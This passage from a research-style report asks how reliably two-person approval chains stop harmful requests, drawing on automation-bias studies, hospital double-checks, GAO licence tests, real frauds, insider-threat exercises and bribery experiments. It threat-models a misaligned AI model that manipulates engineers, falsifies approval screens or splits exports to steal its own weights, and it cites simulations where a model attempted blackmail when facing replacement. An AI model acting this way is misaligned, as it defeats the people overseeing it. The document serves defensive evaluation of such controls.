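The second crew member made no significant difference to either kind of mistake. Participants averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of six opportunities for each. If one person misses 1.85 events in six, or 31%, two people watching independently and equally well would both miss about 10%, or 0.6 events in six. The crews missed far more than that. *Automation bias and errors*, the journal article that followed in 2000, likewise reports that teams and solo performers were equally likely to miss events that the computer failed to announce.

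The study had only 48 crews of each size, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The co-pilots also had a stack of multiplication problems to do, which must have distracted them, though real approvers have other work too. Only the pilot pressed the buttons, so the co-pilot could speak up but had no veto, unlike a second approver who must actively agree. A parallel study with professional pilots also found these errors in two-person crews, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

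Neither instructing people to check the computer nor adding the word "Verify" to every instruction it gave significantly reduced their commission errors. Telling them about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59, but did not reduce omission errors. A company can easily add a reminder to its approval screen, but this evidence suggests the reminder would not help much.

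Another of Skitka's studies shows how much an earlier check can reduce attention. Participants with a computer aid missed on average 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, while those without an aid missed only 0.18 of the same events. The aid improved performance overall because it was right most of the time, but participants who saw it as taking over responsibility made more errors. If approvers come to treat a colleague's signature in the same way, they will be least attentive to the requests that have already fooled that colleague.

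### Double-checks in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient gets them. This is probably the closest everyday equivalent of dual approval, and nurses do it under ordinary working conditions.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of how well nurses follow double-checking rules. They report that nurses carried out the required check for between about 50% and almost 100% of doses, depending on the hospital and the circumstances. Nurses skipped it when they were interrupted or busy, when no second nurse was available, or when they thought the risk was low.

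The lower end of that range would be very damaging to an approval chain. Take two approvers who each let through 10% of bad requests when they check properly, and whose mistakes are independent. If the second approver signs half of all requests without checking, the share that gets past both is

0.10 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 5.5%.

That is more than five times the expected 1%, even without any strong attacks. Unlike a rule on a hospital ward, an approval tool can ensure that a second person clicks, but it cannot make that person read the request.

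Even when the second nurse checks, the check may not be independent. Zhao and colleagues describe checks that range from separate verification to "primed" confirmation, in which the second nurse has already heard the answer. It can also be unclear which nurse is responsible, and junior nurses may hesitate to question what a senior colleague has prepared.

Researchers have mostly not measured how often second checks are independent. Hospitals often record only that a second nurse signed. According to *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, a systematic review of double-checking found that most comparative studies did not define independent checking or examine whether nurses did it. A developer's approval logs likewise show who approved a request and when, but not whether the second approver looked at anything beyond the first signature.

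The benefit to patients is also uncertain. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues that found only three good-quality studies. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses did the checks. The studies lumped careful checks together with hurried ones and ones that existed only on paper, so the average result may well hide a real benefit from the careful checks.

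Some evidence favours using second checks sparingly. In *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of Italian hospitals, units that double-checked the preparation of only their most dangerous drugs detected errors more effectively than units that double-checked every drug. The units may have differed in other ways, so the survey can't establish the cause. But the finding fits the advice of the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, which recommends selective double-checks so that they don't become a ritual. A developer could likewise reserve dual approval for a few very consequential actions.

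### When a second approver adds most

A second approver is most valuable when the things that fool the first are unlikely to fool the second. If the two have different weaknesses, with probabilities θ₁(x) and θ₂(x) of falling for attack x, the formula becomes

P(both fooled) = E[θ₁] × E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂).

The covariance is positive if the same attacks tend to work on both approvers, and negative if attacks that work on one tend to fail on the other. If each approver in the earlier example were instead vulnerable to a different tenth of the attacks, each would still have an error rate of 10%, but only about 0.4% of attacks would get past both, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. The attacker's best choice would work 1.6% of the time, down from 67%.

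Giving the two approvers separate sources of information is the most promising way to make the second catch what the first misses. If both approvers of a weight export rely on the engineer's explanation, a good lie will fool both. The process is much stronger if one of them looks up where the file is going while the other asks the team that supposedly needs it. Neither should rely on a summary that the AI model wrote or on records that it can edit. Different expertise also helps, since people with the same training may share the same misconceptions, as Knight and Leveson's students did.

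The approvers also need a separate channel for checking the request, one that does not run through the person or system that sent it. Hofling's nurses had only the caller's word for who he was. An approver who rings a colleague on a number from the staff directory is harder to fool than one who replies to the message. However, a model that drafts messages for the whole company may be present in both channels. It could also tell each approver the story most likely to convince them, and the success rate in the example would return to 67%. Approvers should therefore work from the same written request, so that the attacker has to use one story on both of them.

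Finally, the second approver should decide without knowing the first verdict. An approval tool can hide each decision until both people have recorded theirs. This keeps either from signing because the other has, though each may still rely on the other to check carefully. The approvers can still discuss the request after recording their decisions and before the export goes ahead, and discussion may have helped Rank and Jacobson's nurses. Any refusal should stay attached to the request. Otherwise the engineer can keep asking until two people agree. If there are 20 possible approvers and each independently gives way 10% of the time, the chance of finding at least two who agree is about 61%.

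A developer can measure most of this in an exercise. Testers send the same dummy request to several pairs of approvers and record how often both approve. That rate estimates E[θ²] for the requests used, without assuming independence. Testers can also show the first verdict to a random half of the second approvers and hide it from the rest. Any difference in approval rates beyond chance is then due to seeing the verdict. Testers should report the results for each request separately, because an average over ten requests can hide one that nearly always works.

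## What have tests and frauds shown where several people must agree?

Published tests almost never report how often an attack gets through a whole chain of approvals. Penetration testers often stop once they have one password or one way into the network, since that is enough to show a problem. The closest thing to a success rate for a whole chain comes from American auditors who repeatedly tried to buy radioactive material under false names.

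### Undercover purchases of radioactive material

Companies use radioactive material in construction gauges, medical equipment and oil drilling. Terrorists could use it in a dirty bomb, which spreads the material with ordinary explosives. A buyer in the United States therefore needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from a state that has taken over its licensing work. The seller must then check that the buyer has one. This is a separation of duties, because one organisation decides who may have the material and another hands it over.

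The seller's checks depend on the amount being bought. Regulators sort quantities into five categories, with category 1 the most dangerous. For categories 1 and 2, the seller must confirm the licence with the regulator or through an official verification system. When the tests took place, a copy of the licence was enough for category 3.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested these controls three times:

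| Test | Attempts | Result | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2 licence applications, then 2 orders | 1 licence granted, 1 application withdrawn; both sellers agreed | NRC suspended licensing and tightened its guidance |
| 2015 | 3 licence applications, then 2 orders | 1 licence granted, 2 not; both sellers agreed | The state revoked the licence; NRC added training |
| 2020–2022 | 3 orders with forged licences | 2 sellers shipped; 1 order stopped | NRC sent reminders and continued work on a stricter rule |

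*Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007) describes the first test. GAO investigators set up two companies that existed only on paper. One applied to NRC for a licence, and the examiner asked it to promise to return its machines to its office between jobs. It had no office, but the investigators faxed the promise, and the licence arrived about four weeks after the application. NRC's guidance listed 12 possible checks on new applicants, such as an internet search, but examiners could skip them if they saw no reason to be suspicious. The other company applied to a state, and GAO withdrew that application when the examiner said she would visit.

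The investigators then altered the NRC licence so that it no longer limited how much they could buy. Both sellers they approached accepted it, and one offered twice as many machines as they had asked for. A representative of one seller said that his company compared each order with the limit on the customer's licence but did not ask NRC whether the licence was accurate. Staff could follow that procedure perfectly without ever detecting a forged licence.

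By 2015, NRC was telling its own offices and the states to visit every applicant they did not know. GAO rented empty premises for three new companies. According to GAO's *Nuclear Security*, a 2016 report with the same short title, officials' scrutiny during the visits stopped two of the applications, but the third reviewer accepted the company's assurances. NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation* adds that this reviewer handed over the licence at the end of the visit, as the state allowed, and that the state later found the reviewer had not followed all its procedures. Issuing the licence on the spot also left no time for a colleague to consider the findings.

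GAO placed one order with the genuine licence and another with an altered copy. Each order was for a category 3 quantity. Together they reached category 2, where sellers would have had to confirm the licence, but neither seller could see the other's order.

For the last test, GAO skipped the application and sent sellers forged licences. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that two American sellers shipped the material, which investigators refused on arrival and sent back. A foreign seller was also ready to sell but first contacted the state regulator, which recognised the forgery and alerted the FBI. No American rule required that seller to check, and it lost a sale by checking. NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* counts five shell companies in this test, although GAO describes only three orders that reached a seller's decision. GAO dropped other possible purchases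 because they would not have tested the right control or because it could not guarantee safe shipping.

In the 2007 and 2015 tests, two of five applications led to sellers agreeing to supply more than the licence allowed. This 40% is the closest any of these tests comes to a success rate for a whole chain, but with only five attempts the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 85%, and the applications did not all face the same rules. GAO also stopped both tests at a promise to deliver, so a seller might still have noticed something before shipping, whereas in the last test the material arrived.

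The sellers added almost nothing to the regulators' check. Once GAO had a licence, sellers accepted all four of its orders. Across the three tests, GAO placed six orders with altered or forged licences, and five succeeded. The one that failed went to the seller who contacted the regulator. The other sellers relied on the regulator's earlier decision, but they learned of it from a licence that the buyer supplied and could alter.

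A developer could easily build the same weakness into its approval chain. Suppose the second approver of a weight export accepts a forwarded message that appears to show the first approval. A manipulated engineer, or a model that drafts the engineer's messages, then needs to fool only one person. The second approver should look up the first approval in a system that the requester cannot edit. The developer should also add up small requests, because a model could otherwise have the engineer split a large export into pieces too small to need two approvals.

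The tests also show how an attacker adapts. NRC began visiting applicants after 2007, and the visits stopped two of the three applications in GAO's 2015 test. So GAO's next test used forged licences to buy by a route on which nobody visits the buyer. If GAO had only repeated the 2015 test, NRC might have got a better result while forged licences still worked. A developer who fixes a weakness should therefore retest the old route and also let the testers choose a new one.

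GAO's investigators used only public information and technology, and in 2007 they did most of the work from their office in Washington. A more capable attacker should do at least as well against the same controls. But GAO did not try to buy category 1 or 2 quantities directly, because sellers must confirm the buyer's licence for those. The tests therefore show that the weaker check used for smaller quantities fails, but they provide little evidence of how often the confirmation requirement works.

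NRC was slow to require the strict check for category 3. Its staff recommended against doing so in 2017, but in December 2021 its commissioners ordered work on a rule to require it. After GAO's last test, officials said they could order sellers to telephone the regulator immediately but saw no sufficient basis for doing so. They considered only prompt deaths and immediate health effects from radiation, while GAO also considered the billions of dollars that a dirty bomb could cost. In March 2024, NRC officials still did not know when they would finish the rule. An organisation can fail a test, agree about what happened and still decide that the missing control is not worth its cost. A developer that cites an exercise in a safety case should therefore state which weaknesses it has fixed.

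### Buggy patches sent to the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs on most of the world's servers. Anyone can propose a change to its code, called a patch, by emailing it to the developers. The maintainers responsible for that part of the kernel review the patch and, if they accept it, pass it to more senior maintainers. This is a form of owner review, and companies use similar procedures for their own code, including code that AI models write.

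In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether a malicious contributor could get past the reviewers. They prepared "hypocrite commits", small patches that fix a minor problem but also introduce a security flaw. Their paper claimed that such patches could pass code review, and a leading security conference accepted it.

The conference's programme committee re-examined the evidence in a statement (IEEE S&P, 2021). The researchers had sent five patches from two anonymous email accounts. Three contained bugs, and the developers accepted none of them. Another was meant to be harmful but turned out to be a valid fix, and the developers accepted it. The fifth had nothing to do with the study, and the researchers had sent it from one of those accounts by accident.

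So the success rate was zero out of three, which doesn't show that review is easy to defeat and is only weak evidence that it works. If the developers let through half of all such patches, three in a row would still fail one time in eight. The committee also found that the developers rejected the patches for various reasons, not necessarily because of the bugs. If a reviewer rejects a harmful patch for its formatting, for example, the attacker can correct the formatting and try again. Testers should therefore record why an approver refused as well as whether they did.

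The researchers had not asked the kernel developers for consent or told them afterwards what had happened. The committee objected to both omissions, and to the risk of putting bugs into software that so many people depend on. It thought a controlled experiment on a simulated software project would have been at least as informative and much less risky.

The dispute grew in April 2021, when other patches from the same research group aroused suspicion. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* describes how the senior kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman asked the community to stop accepting patches from the university and to review everything it had already contributed. The review found that none of the deliberately buggy code had reached the main version of the kernel, but it took a lot of work. A reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report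 on the UMN affair* (2021), a news item about the Linux Foundation's inquiry, noted that the inquiry's report thanked 85 developers for their help.

Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper and called their study design inappropriate, and the university apologised. In *Re*, a reply on the kernel mailing list to the inquiry's report, Machek (2021) pointed out that the university had deceived nobody in 2021, although developers were still describing its patches as bad-faith tests in late April. He asked whether the developers owed the university an apology.

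Some of LWN's readers compared the experiment to the fake phishing emails that employers send without asking each employee. Others replied that an employer authorises such tests and that employees accept conditions when they use its systems. By that reasoning, an AI developer has a better claim to test its own approvers than outside academics had to test volunteers. One of the researchers who had complained to the conference argued that wasting people's time is already a harm, and that deceiving them without consent requires close oversight by an independent committee. A developer would still be wise to tell staff that exercises take place, have someone independent review the plan, and explain the result to those involved.

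Outsiders are now unlikely to repeat the experiment on a larger scale. The Linux kernel documentation's *Researcher Guidelines* require anyone doing active research on developers' behaviour to disclose it fully to each developer involved and get their explicit agreement. Asking for consent would also warn developers of the test, losing the advantage of surprise.

The conference's own approval chain also failed. All four reviewers recommended the paper, so the committee never discussed it at its meeting. One reviewer had briefly mentioned a possible ethical problem, but nobody followed it up. When outsiders complained in November 2020, the chairs sent the researchers to their university's ethics board, which decided that the study was not research on human subjects. The chairs and reviewers relied on that decision and kept the paper. The committee didn't find out until 2021 that the board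 had received too little detail about the experiment.

This was an accident rather than an attack, but a manipulative model could exploit the same habits. If a company discusses only the requests on which approvers disagree, it will never discuss those that fooled everyone. It would be safer to have someone examine a random sample of unanimous approvals from scratch. The later reliance on the ethics board shows how one organisation can defer to another, accepting its verdict without asking what information the verdict was based on.

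### Tests of banks and critical infrastructure

Regulators run much more realistic tests than the one on Linux, but publish less about individual attempts. In CBEST, a British scheme for financial firms, testers use intelligence about real attackers to imitate them. The Bank of England (2025) says the scheme tests how well firms protect themselves, detect attacks and respond. The results come from banks, insurers, asset managers and the companies that run financial markets.

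The legal blog Regulation Tomorrow summarises some of the weaknesses that CBEST testers have exploited. Staff fell for phishing and other social engineering, and routinely stored passwords in unprotected places. Some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was contacting them.

The helpdesks are the most important of these for an approval chain. If a helpdesk resets an approver's login for anybody who asks convincingly, an attacker can approve a request in the approver's name, however good the approver's judgement is. An exercise on approvers alone would miss this, so the staff who reset accounts and change permissions also belong in the test, even if the written approval rule does not mention them.

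These findings describe common weaknesses, not success rates. They show that testers exploited helpdesks, but not how many they tried, how often a caller failed, or whether a second person at the bank would have stopped a harmful payment.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also sends teams to attack organisations that ask for a test. In an assessment it described in 2023, its team used tailored phishing emails to enter the network of a large critical-infrastructure organisation, then moved between several of the organisation's sites. The organisation did not detect the team, even when the team tried to set off a response. However, a prompt for an additional login factor kept the team out of one of the most sensitive systems.

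That is a useful assumed-breach result because a safeguard held after an employee's computer was compromised. But the safeguard was technical, whereas the harm-limiting claim often depends on a second person noticing that a colleague's request is wrong. A developer with a similar result should treat it as evidence about its login system, not its approvers.

### Two large thefts

In a real fraud, the attacker wants to succeed and the organisation does not know it is being tested. Two recent losses show how criminals can get past controls that depend on several people.

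In early 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer and asked for a confidential transaction. The employee was suspicious at first, but a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several other colleagues reassured them. Everyone else on the call was an AI-generated imitation. The employee made 15 transfers worth about 200 million Hong Kong dollars, or 25 million US dollars.

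The employee sensibly checked a strange message with other people, but the check failed because the criminals controlled it too. Several colleagues seemed to agree, but no real colleague had looked at the request. The fraud is good evidence that a familiar face on a call should not count as an approval, but we can infer little from it about how often a real second approver would have been fooled.

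The theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, came closer to defeating a true multi-person control. Bybit kept much of its ether in a wallet that could pay out only after several people had signed. In February 2025 the signers approved what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own wallets, but the transaction gave attackers control of the wallet, and they took about $1.5 billion. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

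The attackers did not have to persuade each signer separately, because the signers all viewed transactions on the same web page. The attackers broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, which supplied the wallet software, and changed the page so that it displayed the expected transfer but sent a different transaction to be signed. The signers used separate hardware devices to sign, but these did not show the transaction in a form that people could easily check. The altered page behaved normally for other customers, so testing it with an ordinary account would not have revealed the change.

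More signatures would probably not have helped if every additional signer had relied on the same page. In the dependence formula, this counts as an attack that fools every approver. One signer who decoded the transaction on an independent system could have given more protection than any number who relied on the page.

For a developer, the corresponding weak point is the approval screen. An AI model that writes code for the approval tool, or summarises requests for the people who use it, may be able to change what every approver sees. An exercise does not test for this if it sends deceptive requests through a screen that displays them accurately.

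We can't infer from either theft how often such attacks work. Suppose ten frauds got past dual approval in a year. If criminals made 20 attempts, dual approval stopped half of them, but if they made 20,000, it stopped 99.95%. We rarely know the number of attempts, because companies have little reason to announce that an approver refused a suspicious request and may not record the refusal. The number of successes is also uncertain, because some frauds are never discovered or reported.

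We can't infer from known cases which kind of failure is most common, because an imitation of a chief financial officer makes the news, while an approver who signs without reading may never be noticed. But the cases can disprove a claim that a certain failure is impossible, and they give testers something specific to try.

### How the chains failed

The failures fall into four groups, which call for different remedies and different exercises.

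An attacker who impersonates an approver can defeat an approval chain even if the real approvers make no mistakes. This happened in the Arup call and could happen through the helpdesks described in the CBEST findings. Physical security keys and calls to a known number make it harder. An exercise that tests for impersonation has to cover account recovery and every channel through which staff accept approvals, such as video calls and chat messages, as well as the official approval tool.

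At Bybit, the approvers were genuine but all saw the same false information. Training approvers to be more careful would do little if the screen shows them nothing suspicious. To test for this weakness, testers should make a harmless dummy request that appears differently on the main screen than in an independent record, and see whether any approver compares the two. A developer can also measure how often approvers consult the independent record for ordinary requests, since a record they never consult provides no protection.

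With deference, both approvers can object, but one relies on the other's decision. GAO's sellers relied on the regulator, and the conference relied on the university's ethics board. The measures from the previous section apply here: giving each approver separate sources of information, and running an exercise that hides the first verdict from some of them.

Finally, an attacker can bypass the chain of approval. GAO avoided the regulator entirely by forging licences, and in 2015 it avoided the stricter check on a single large order by placing two smaller ones. Adding an approver to the official route doesn't stop an attacker who uses another route. Testers should start from the harmful result, such as the dummy file leaving the company, and be free to look for any route to it within the rules of the exercise. They would then also find routes through emergency procedures, administrator accounts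 and small requests that no one adds up.

An attack may use more than one of these failures. GAO's altered licences worked because the sellers deferred to the regulator and because the buyer supplied the only evidence of the regulator's decision. If the sellers had stopped deferring but still relied on the buyer for that evidence, they would have been basing their own judgement on a forged document.

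The remedies can also interfere with each other. Giving all approvers the same written request keeps an attacker from tailoring the story to each of them, but it also means one falsified screen could deceive them all unless each approver checks part of the request against a separate source.

To calculate a success rate for the chain, testers need to count every attempt to get from the initial request to the harmful result, including those that fail at the first step. They should also record how far each attempt got and which control stopped it. None of the tests described here did this often enough to give a usable rate, so a developer that wants to put a number on its harm-limiting claim will have to measure the rate on its own chain.

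## What do insider-threat exercises add, and what can they not try?

An insider-threat exercise lets a developer test the approvers without first fooling the engineer. In the assumed-breach version, management asks a real engineer to act as if the model had already won them over, and testers measure how far that engineer gets. The harm-limiting claim also starts from an engineer who has been won over, so the result is a direct estimate of P(A and B | E), the chance that both colleagues then approve.

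The engineer need not play someone who means harm. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* applies the term "insider threat" even to people who harm their organisation unwittingly. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025), the source of the framework for manipulation safety cases, suggests that a model might persuade an employee that the model deserves moral concern and should be free. Such an employee would break the rules in good faith, and their sincerity might convince colleagues more than a thief's excuses would.

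### One exercise, step by step

For an exercise on the weight-export rule, a senior manager gives written authorisation. Besides that manager, only the planted engineer, a small test team, a lawyer and one person in the security team know about the exercise. The security contact is told so that they can stop colleagues from calling the police or shutting down the company's systems over a dummy file. The approvers, their managers and the security staff on duty are not told, because the testers want to see how they normally behave. The company should decide beforehand that it will not punish anyone for approving.

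The testers use a dummy file in place of the weights. It contains random numbers but has the same size, format and label, so it sets off the same automatic alarms. A hidden identifier lets them trace any copies. The file goes to an outside server that the company controls. The testers also set up the export tool so that this request can release only the dummy, whatever the approvers agree to. Otherwise a mistake in the exercise could cause a real leak.

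The planted engineer should have worked at the company for years. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes a Russian nuclear institute where staff had to pass two radiation detectors on the way to a vault of weapons-grade material. On Thursdays, work in the building next door set off the more sensitive detector, so the staff switched it off. Any insider planning a theft would have known to choose a Thursday. An AI developer's engineers may know equally useful things that an outside tester would not, such as which approver signs quickly before a weekend.

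The engineer may invent a reason for the export, mention a deadline, send reminders and answer questions with more lies. The engineer may not use threats, gifts, private information about colleagues or false claims that someone is in danger. Testers keep all the messages so they can later see what the engineer said before each approval.

The exercise ends when the dummy file arrives, when the engineer has used up an agreed number of attempts, or when time runs out. The testers also stop if someone becomes distressed. A report to security should not end the exercise immediately, because the testers still need to learn whether security stops the export in time. They record four outcomes:

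| Outcome | What the testers record |
|---|---|
| Blocked | Who or what stopped the export, at which step and for what reason |
| Reported | Who alerted security, and whether they did so before or after approving |
| Completed | Whether the dummy file reached the outside server |
| Time to detection | How long after the first request security realised that something was wrong |

One attempt can have several of these outcomes. Suppose the second colleague approves the transfer at 3:00, it takes 40 minutes, and security notices at 4:00. Security has detected the insider, but real weights would already be gone. Bunn and Sagan compare searching for stolen nuclear material to looking for a needle in a haystack, and stolen weights would be even harder to recover because a thief can copy them. For the harm-limiting claim, detection should count only if it comes early enough to stop the transfer.

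An engineer who knows the exercise is a test and has to keep working with the approvers may not push very hard. It helps to use several engineers and to agree beforehand how persistent they must be.

The engineer's skill at persuading colleagues also needs testing, because a model that has captured the engineer could help with that too. Testers can randomly choose half of the requests for the engineer to write with an AI model, which drafts the messages and suggests answers to objections, and have the engineer write the rest alone. Suppose both approvers agree to 10% of the unaided requests, and AI help doubles this to 20%. Testers would need about 200 requests of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, and staff would notice long before the company had sent 400 bogus requests. If AI help raised the rate to 50%, about 20 of each kind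 would be enough. An exercise on the real approval chain can therefore reveal only a very large effect. To look for smaller ones, a developer could use routine, low-stakes requests or volunteers.

### What nuclear security has learned

Operators of nuclear sites have worried about insiders for decades. According to Bunn and Sagan, insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Two-person rules are a standard defence, but *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a Sandia National Laboratories history of the practice, describes two British robberies that defeated them.

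In 1983, six armed men broke into a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport. Only two guards had keys to the vault, and each knew just part of the combination. The robbers poured flammable liquid over both guards, who gave in, and left with three tons of gold. An employee had given the robbers a key to the front door, information about the alarm and the names of the two guards.

In 2004, opening the vault at the Northern Bank in Belfast required two officials. Criminals took one official's family and the other's wife hostage, and the two men helped steal £26.5 million. Prosecutors later accused one of the men of taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.

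Brink's-Mat is the more troubling case for a harm-limiting claim. The one disloyal employee could not have opened the vault, but he could tell the robbers whom to threaten. An assumed-breach exercise that tests only whether the engineer can get two signatures would miss this, so testers should also record what the engineer learns about the approvers and could pass on.

The developer can make that information less useful by having the approval tool choose the approvers at random after the engineer files a request. If there are 20 possible approvers and the attacker controls two of them, the chance that the tool picks both is 1 in 190, as long as the engineer can't withdraw the request and try again. Random selection works better with a long list of approvers, which conflicts with the earlier advice to keep the list short to protect against stolen passwords. A company that requires physical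 security keys can more safely use a longer list.

Many nuclear sites plan for only one insider. Bunn and Sagan cite a survey of nuclear security experts in which most considered a single insider a highly credible threat, but none said the same of several insiders working together. Yet conspiracies accounted for about 10% of the crimes in one database of insider crime. That figure is too high to dismiss the possibility that a second approver is compromised, though it doesn't measure how likely that is. Bunn and Sagan recommend that red teams work out how groups of insiders might steal material.

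An AI developer can run an insider-threat exercise by having the engineer and one of the approvers play insiders, which leaves one loyal person in the approval chain. The exercise then measures P(B | A, E), the chance that the last approver agrees once the other two have. If that person usually signs, the company's safety depends on the model never winning over a second employee.

Exercises are a poor test of whether colleagues notice warning signs. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems. Of these insiders, 97% had already worried supervisors or co-workers, but their organisations ignored the signs. If management picks a reliable engineer to play the insider, colleagues will have no such history to notice.

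Bunn and Sagan also point out that a fully realistic test at a nuclear site could put the testers in danger. An AI developer whose exercise involves only a dummy file has much less reason to warn its staff about the test beforehand.

### The forewarned guards at Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Tennessee makes nuclear weapons components and stores enriched uranium for the US Department of Energy (DOE). Its guards practised against staged attacks. Each live test cost $50,000 to $85,000, so planners explored scenarios on a computer first, then checked some with real people.

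In June 2003 the guards faced four simulated attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two, but they won all four. The DOE site manager became suspicious and asked for an investigation. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) found that two of the participating guards had seen the simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this had affected their actions, but the inspectors judged the results "tainted" and unreliable.

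The inspectors then interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors about earlier tests. Several said that since the mid-1980s managers had been telling guards which building and wall the attackers would choose. Others said guards had disabled the laser sensors that recorded whether they had been shot, for example by removing the batteries or covering the sensors with mud. The inspectors found these accounts credible but had no documents to confirm them. Two employees named by witnesses denied passing on secret information. Bunn and Sagan present the cheating as established fact, which goes further than the inspectors did.

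The guards worked for a private contractor, Wackenhut, which also helped to plan the tests. According to Bunn and Sagan, Wackenhut received ratings of "outstanding" and $2.2 million in bonuses for its performance in exercises. An AI developer would have a similar conflict of interest if it could not release a model until its staff had passed such an exercise. Somebody with no stake in the release should design the exercise and keep the details confidential.

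The problem came to light only because the planners had predicted how the guards would do. Without that prediction, four victories would have looked like good news. A developer should likewise have independent testers write down how many requests they expect to get through, and look for leaks if the staff do much better than predicted.

Y-12 had another leak in 2012. That July, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences and reached a building that stored weapons-grade uranium. Federal inspectors came to examine the site's security, and the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) describes how one of their tests leaked. According to *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*, the government emailed the test to the contractor that ran the site, which forwarded it to a manager at the guard company. The test eventually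 reached the guards, who treated it as a "training aid" although its heading identified it as the test key. The government's email had not told the recipient to keep the test secret.

The guards' employer denied intending to cheat, and the inspector general could not disprove this. Carelessness can evidently spoil a test as much as cheating can. Oak Ridge Today reports that the inspector general recommended clearer rules on when to use "trusted agents", the insiders who know about a test and must keep it secret. A developer should name these people in writing, tell each of them not to pass anything on, and ask staff after the exercise whether they had heard about it beforehand.

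### What an employer may not do to its staff

A manipulative model would not have to follow the limits testers set for the planted engineer. It might use a secret an employee confided to it, or promise a fortune for help. Dassanayake and colleagues also describe a model that earns safety researchers' trust through months of useful work and then asks for more access.

Testers cannot use blackmail or threats in an exercise. An employer can authorise them to break into its own systems, but it cannot consent to blackmail on an employee's behalf. The employee would be frightened even if the tester never meant to carry out the threat, and in many countries the tester would be committing a crime.

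The law on fake bribes is less clear, since the employer has approved the offer. But the test might tempt someone into misconduct they would never otherwise have considered, and the company would then have to decide what to do with an employee who accepted. The company would also learn little from offering a small bribe, and a large one would have to be believable.

Pretending to be a colleague's friend for months would be a serious deception even if it were legal. People would confide in the colleague and later find out that the friendship had been an assignment. The academics who sent flawed patches to Linux developers drew complaints over a handful of emails, and a false friendship would be far more intrusive. Privacy and employment law may also restrict how an employer monitors or deceives its staff. These laws differ between countries, so an AI developer needs legal advice wherever it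 runs an exercise.

Instead of testing threats on staff, the developer can most safely assume that they work. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of major crimes that found coercion often succeeds, and no background check can stop people from protecting their families. The developer can then plant two insiders, as described above, and see what the remaining controls stop. It can also give staff a discreet way to signal that someone is coercing them, and run drills in which a planted approver uses the signal. These drills would show whether security responds properly, but not whether a frightened person would dare to use the signal.

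A developer can test how much staff already rely on the model instead of faking a friendship with them. Testers could insert harmless errors into the model's routine advice and compare how often long-standing users and newcomers catch them. If long-standing users catch fewer, they may trust the model enough for it to exploit them, although people who trust its advice about code would not necessarily help it escape.

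Testers can more easily study whether a model would attempt blackmail, because they can invent the victim. Dassanayake and colleagues cite simulations by Anthropic in which Claude Opus 4 attempted to blackmail a fictional engineer 84% of the time when it faced replacement. Using a fictional engineer put no real employee at risk, but it also meant the simulations could not show how a real employee would respond. When Dassanayake and colleagues wrote in 2025, nobody had tested a complete manipulation attack, in which a model tries to get people to help it disable oversight or steal its weights.

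### Bribery games

Economists have studied bribery with volunteers, small sums of money and no deception about the rules. Several of their experiments test the four-eyes principle, which requires two people to agree.

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, had 192 participants at the University of Munich play a game with a briber and either one or two officials. In each round the briber could send up to 12 units, worth 5 cents each, and the experimenter tripled the amount. An official who accepted could keep the money without returning the favour, or spend 4 units to return it. Returning it earned the briber 16 units but cost other participants, or in some sessions a medical charity, 24 units. A purely selfish official would not return the favour, so a briber who expected this would send nothing. But the same people played together for ten rounds, which gave them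 time to build trust.

When there were two officials, they first voted separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's votes and voted again. If they still disagreed, they could chat anonymously for a minute. The corrupt deal went ahead only if both agreed in the end.

A single official completed the corrupt deal 25% of the time. Two officials completed it 47% of the time when each received the full bribe, and 42% when they had to share it. If each had been willing 25% of the time and had decided independently, about 6% of deals would have succeeded.

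Most of the increase in corrupt deals over the one-official setup came after the first vote. With the full bribe, the officials initially disagreed in 32% of cases, and 73% of those cases still ended in a corrupt deal. With the shared bribe, they initially disagreed in 39% of cases, and 53% of those ended in a corrupt deal. If the first vote had been final, about 24% of deals would have gone through with the full bribe and 22% with the shared bribe, roughly the same as with one official. This comparison is imperfect because conversations in earlier rounds may have influenced later first votes.

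The chat messages suggest why people gave in. Only about 12% of statements mentioned the harm to others, while more than half were about getting more money from the briber.

Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, tested conversation more directly. In this student seminar project with 177 participants, two officials each had to accept or reject a bribe, and some pairs could chat for 30 seconds first. Chatting barely changed how often individual officials accepted, from 50% to 52%, but it raised the share of bribes that both accepted from 25% to 41%. The 25% is what we would expect if the two officials decided independently. Conversation made them more likely to agree, whether they accepted or refused. The participants played for snacks, and the experimenter represented harm to society by tearing up a sheet of paper, so this is weak evidence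 about serious corruption.

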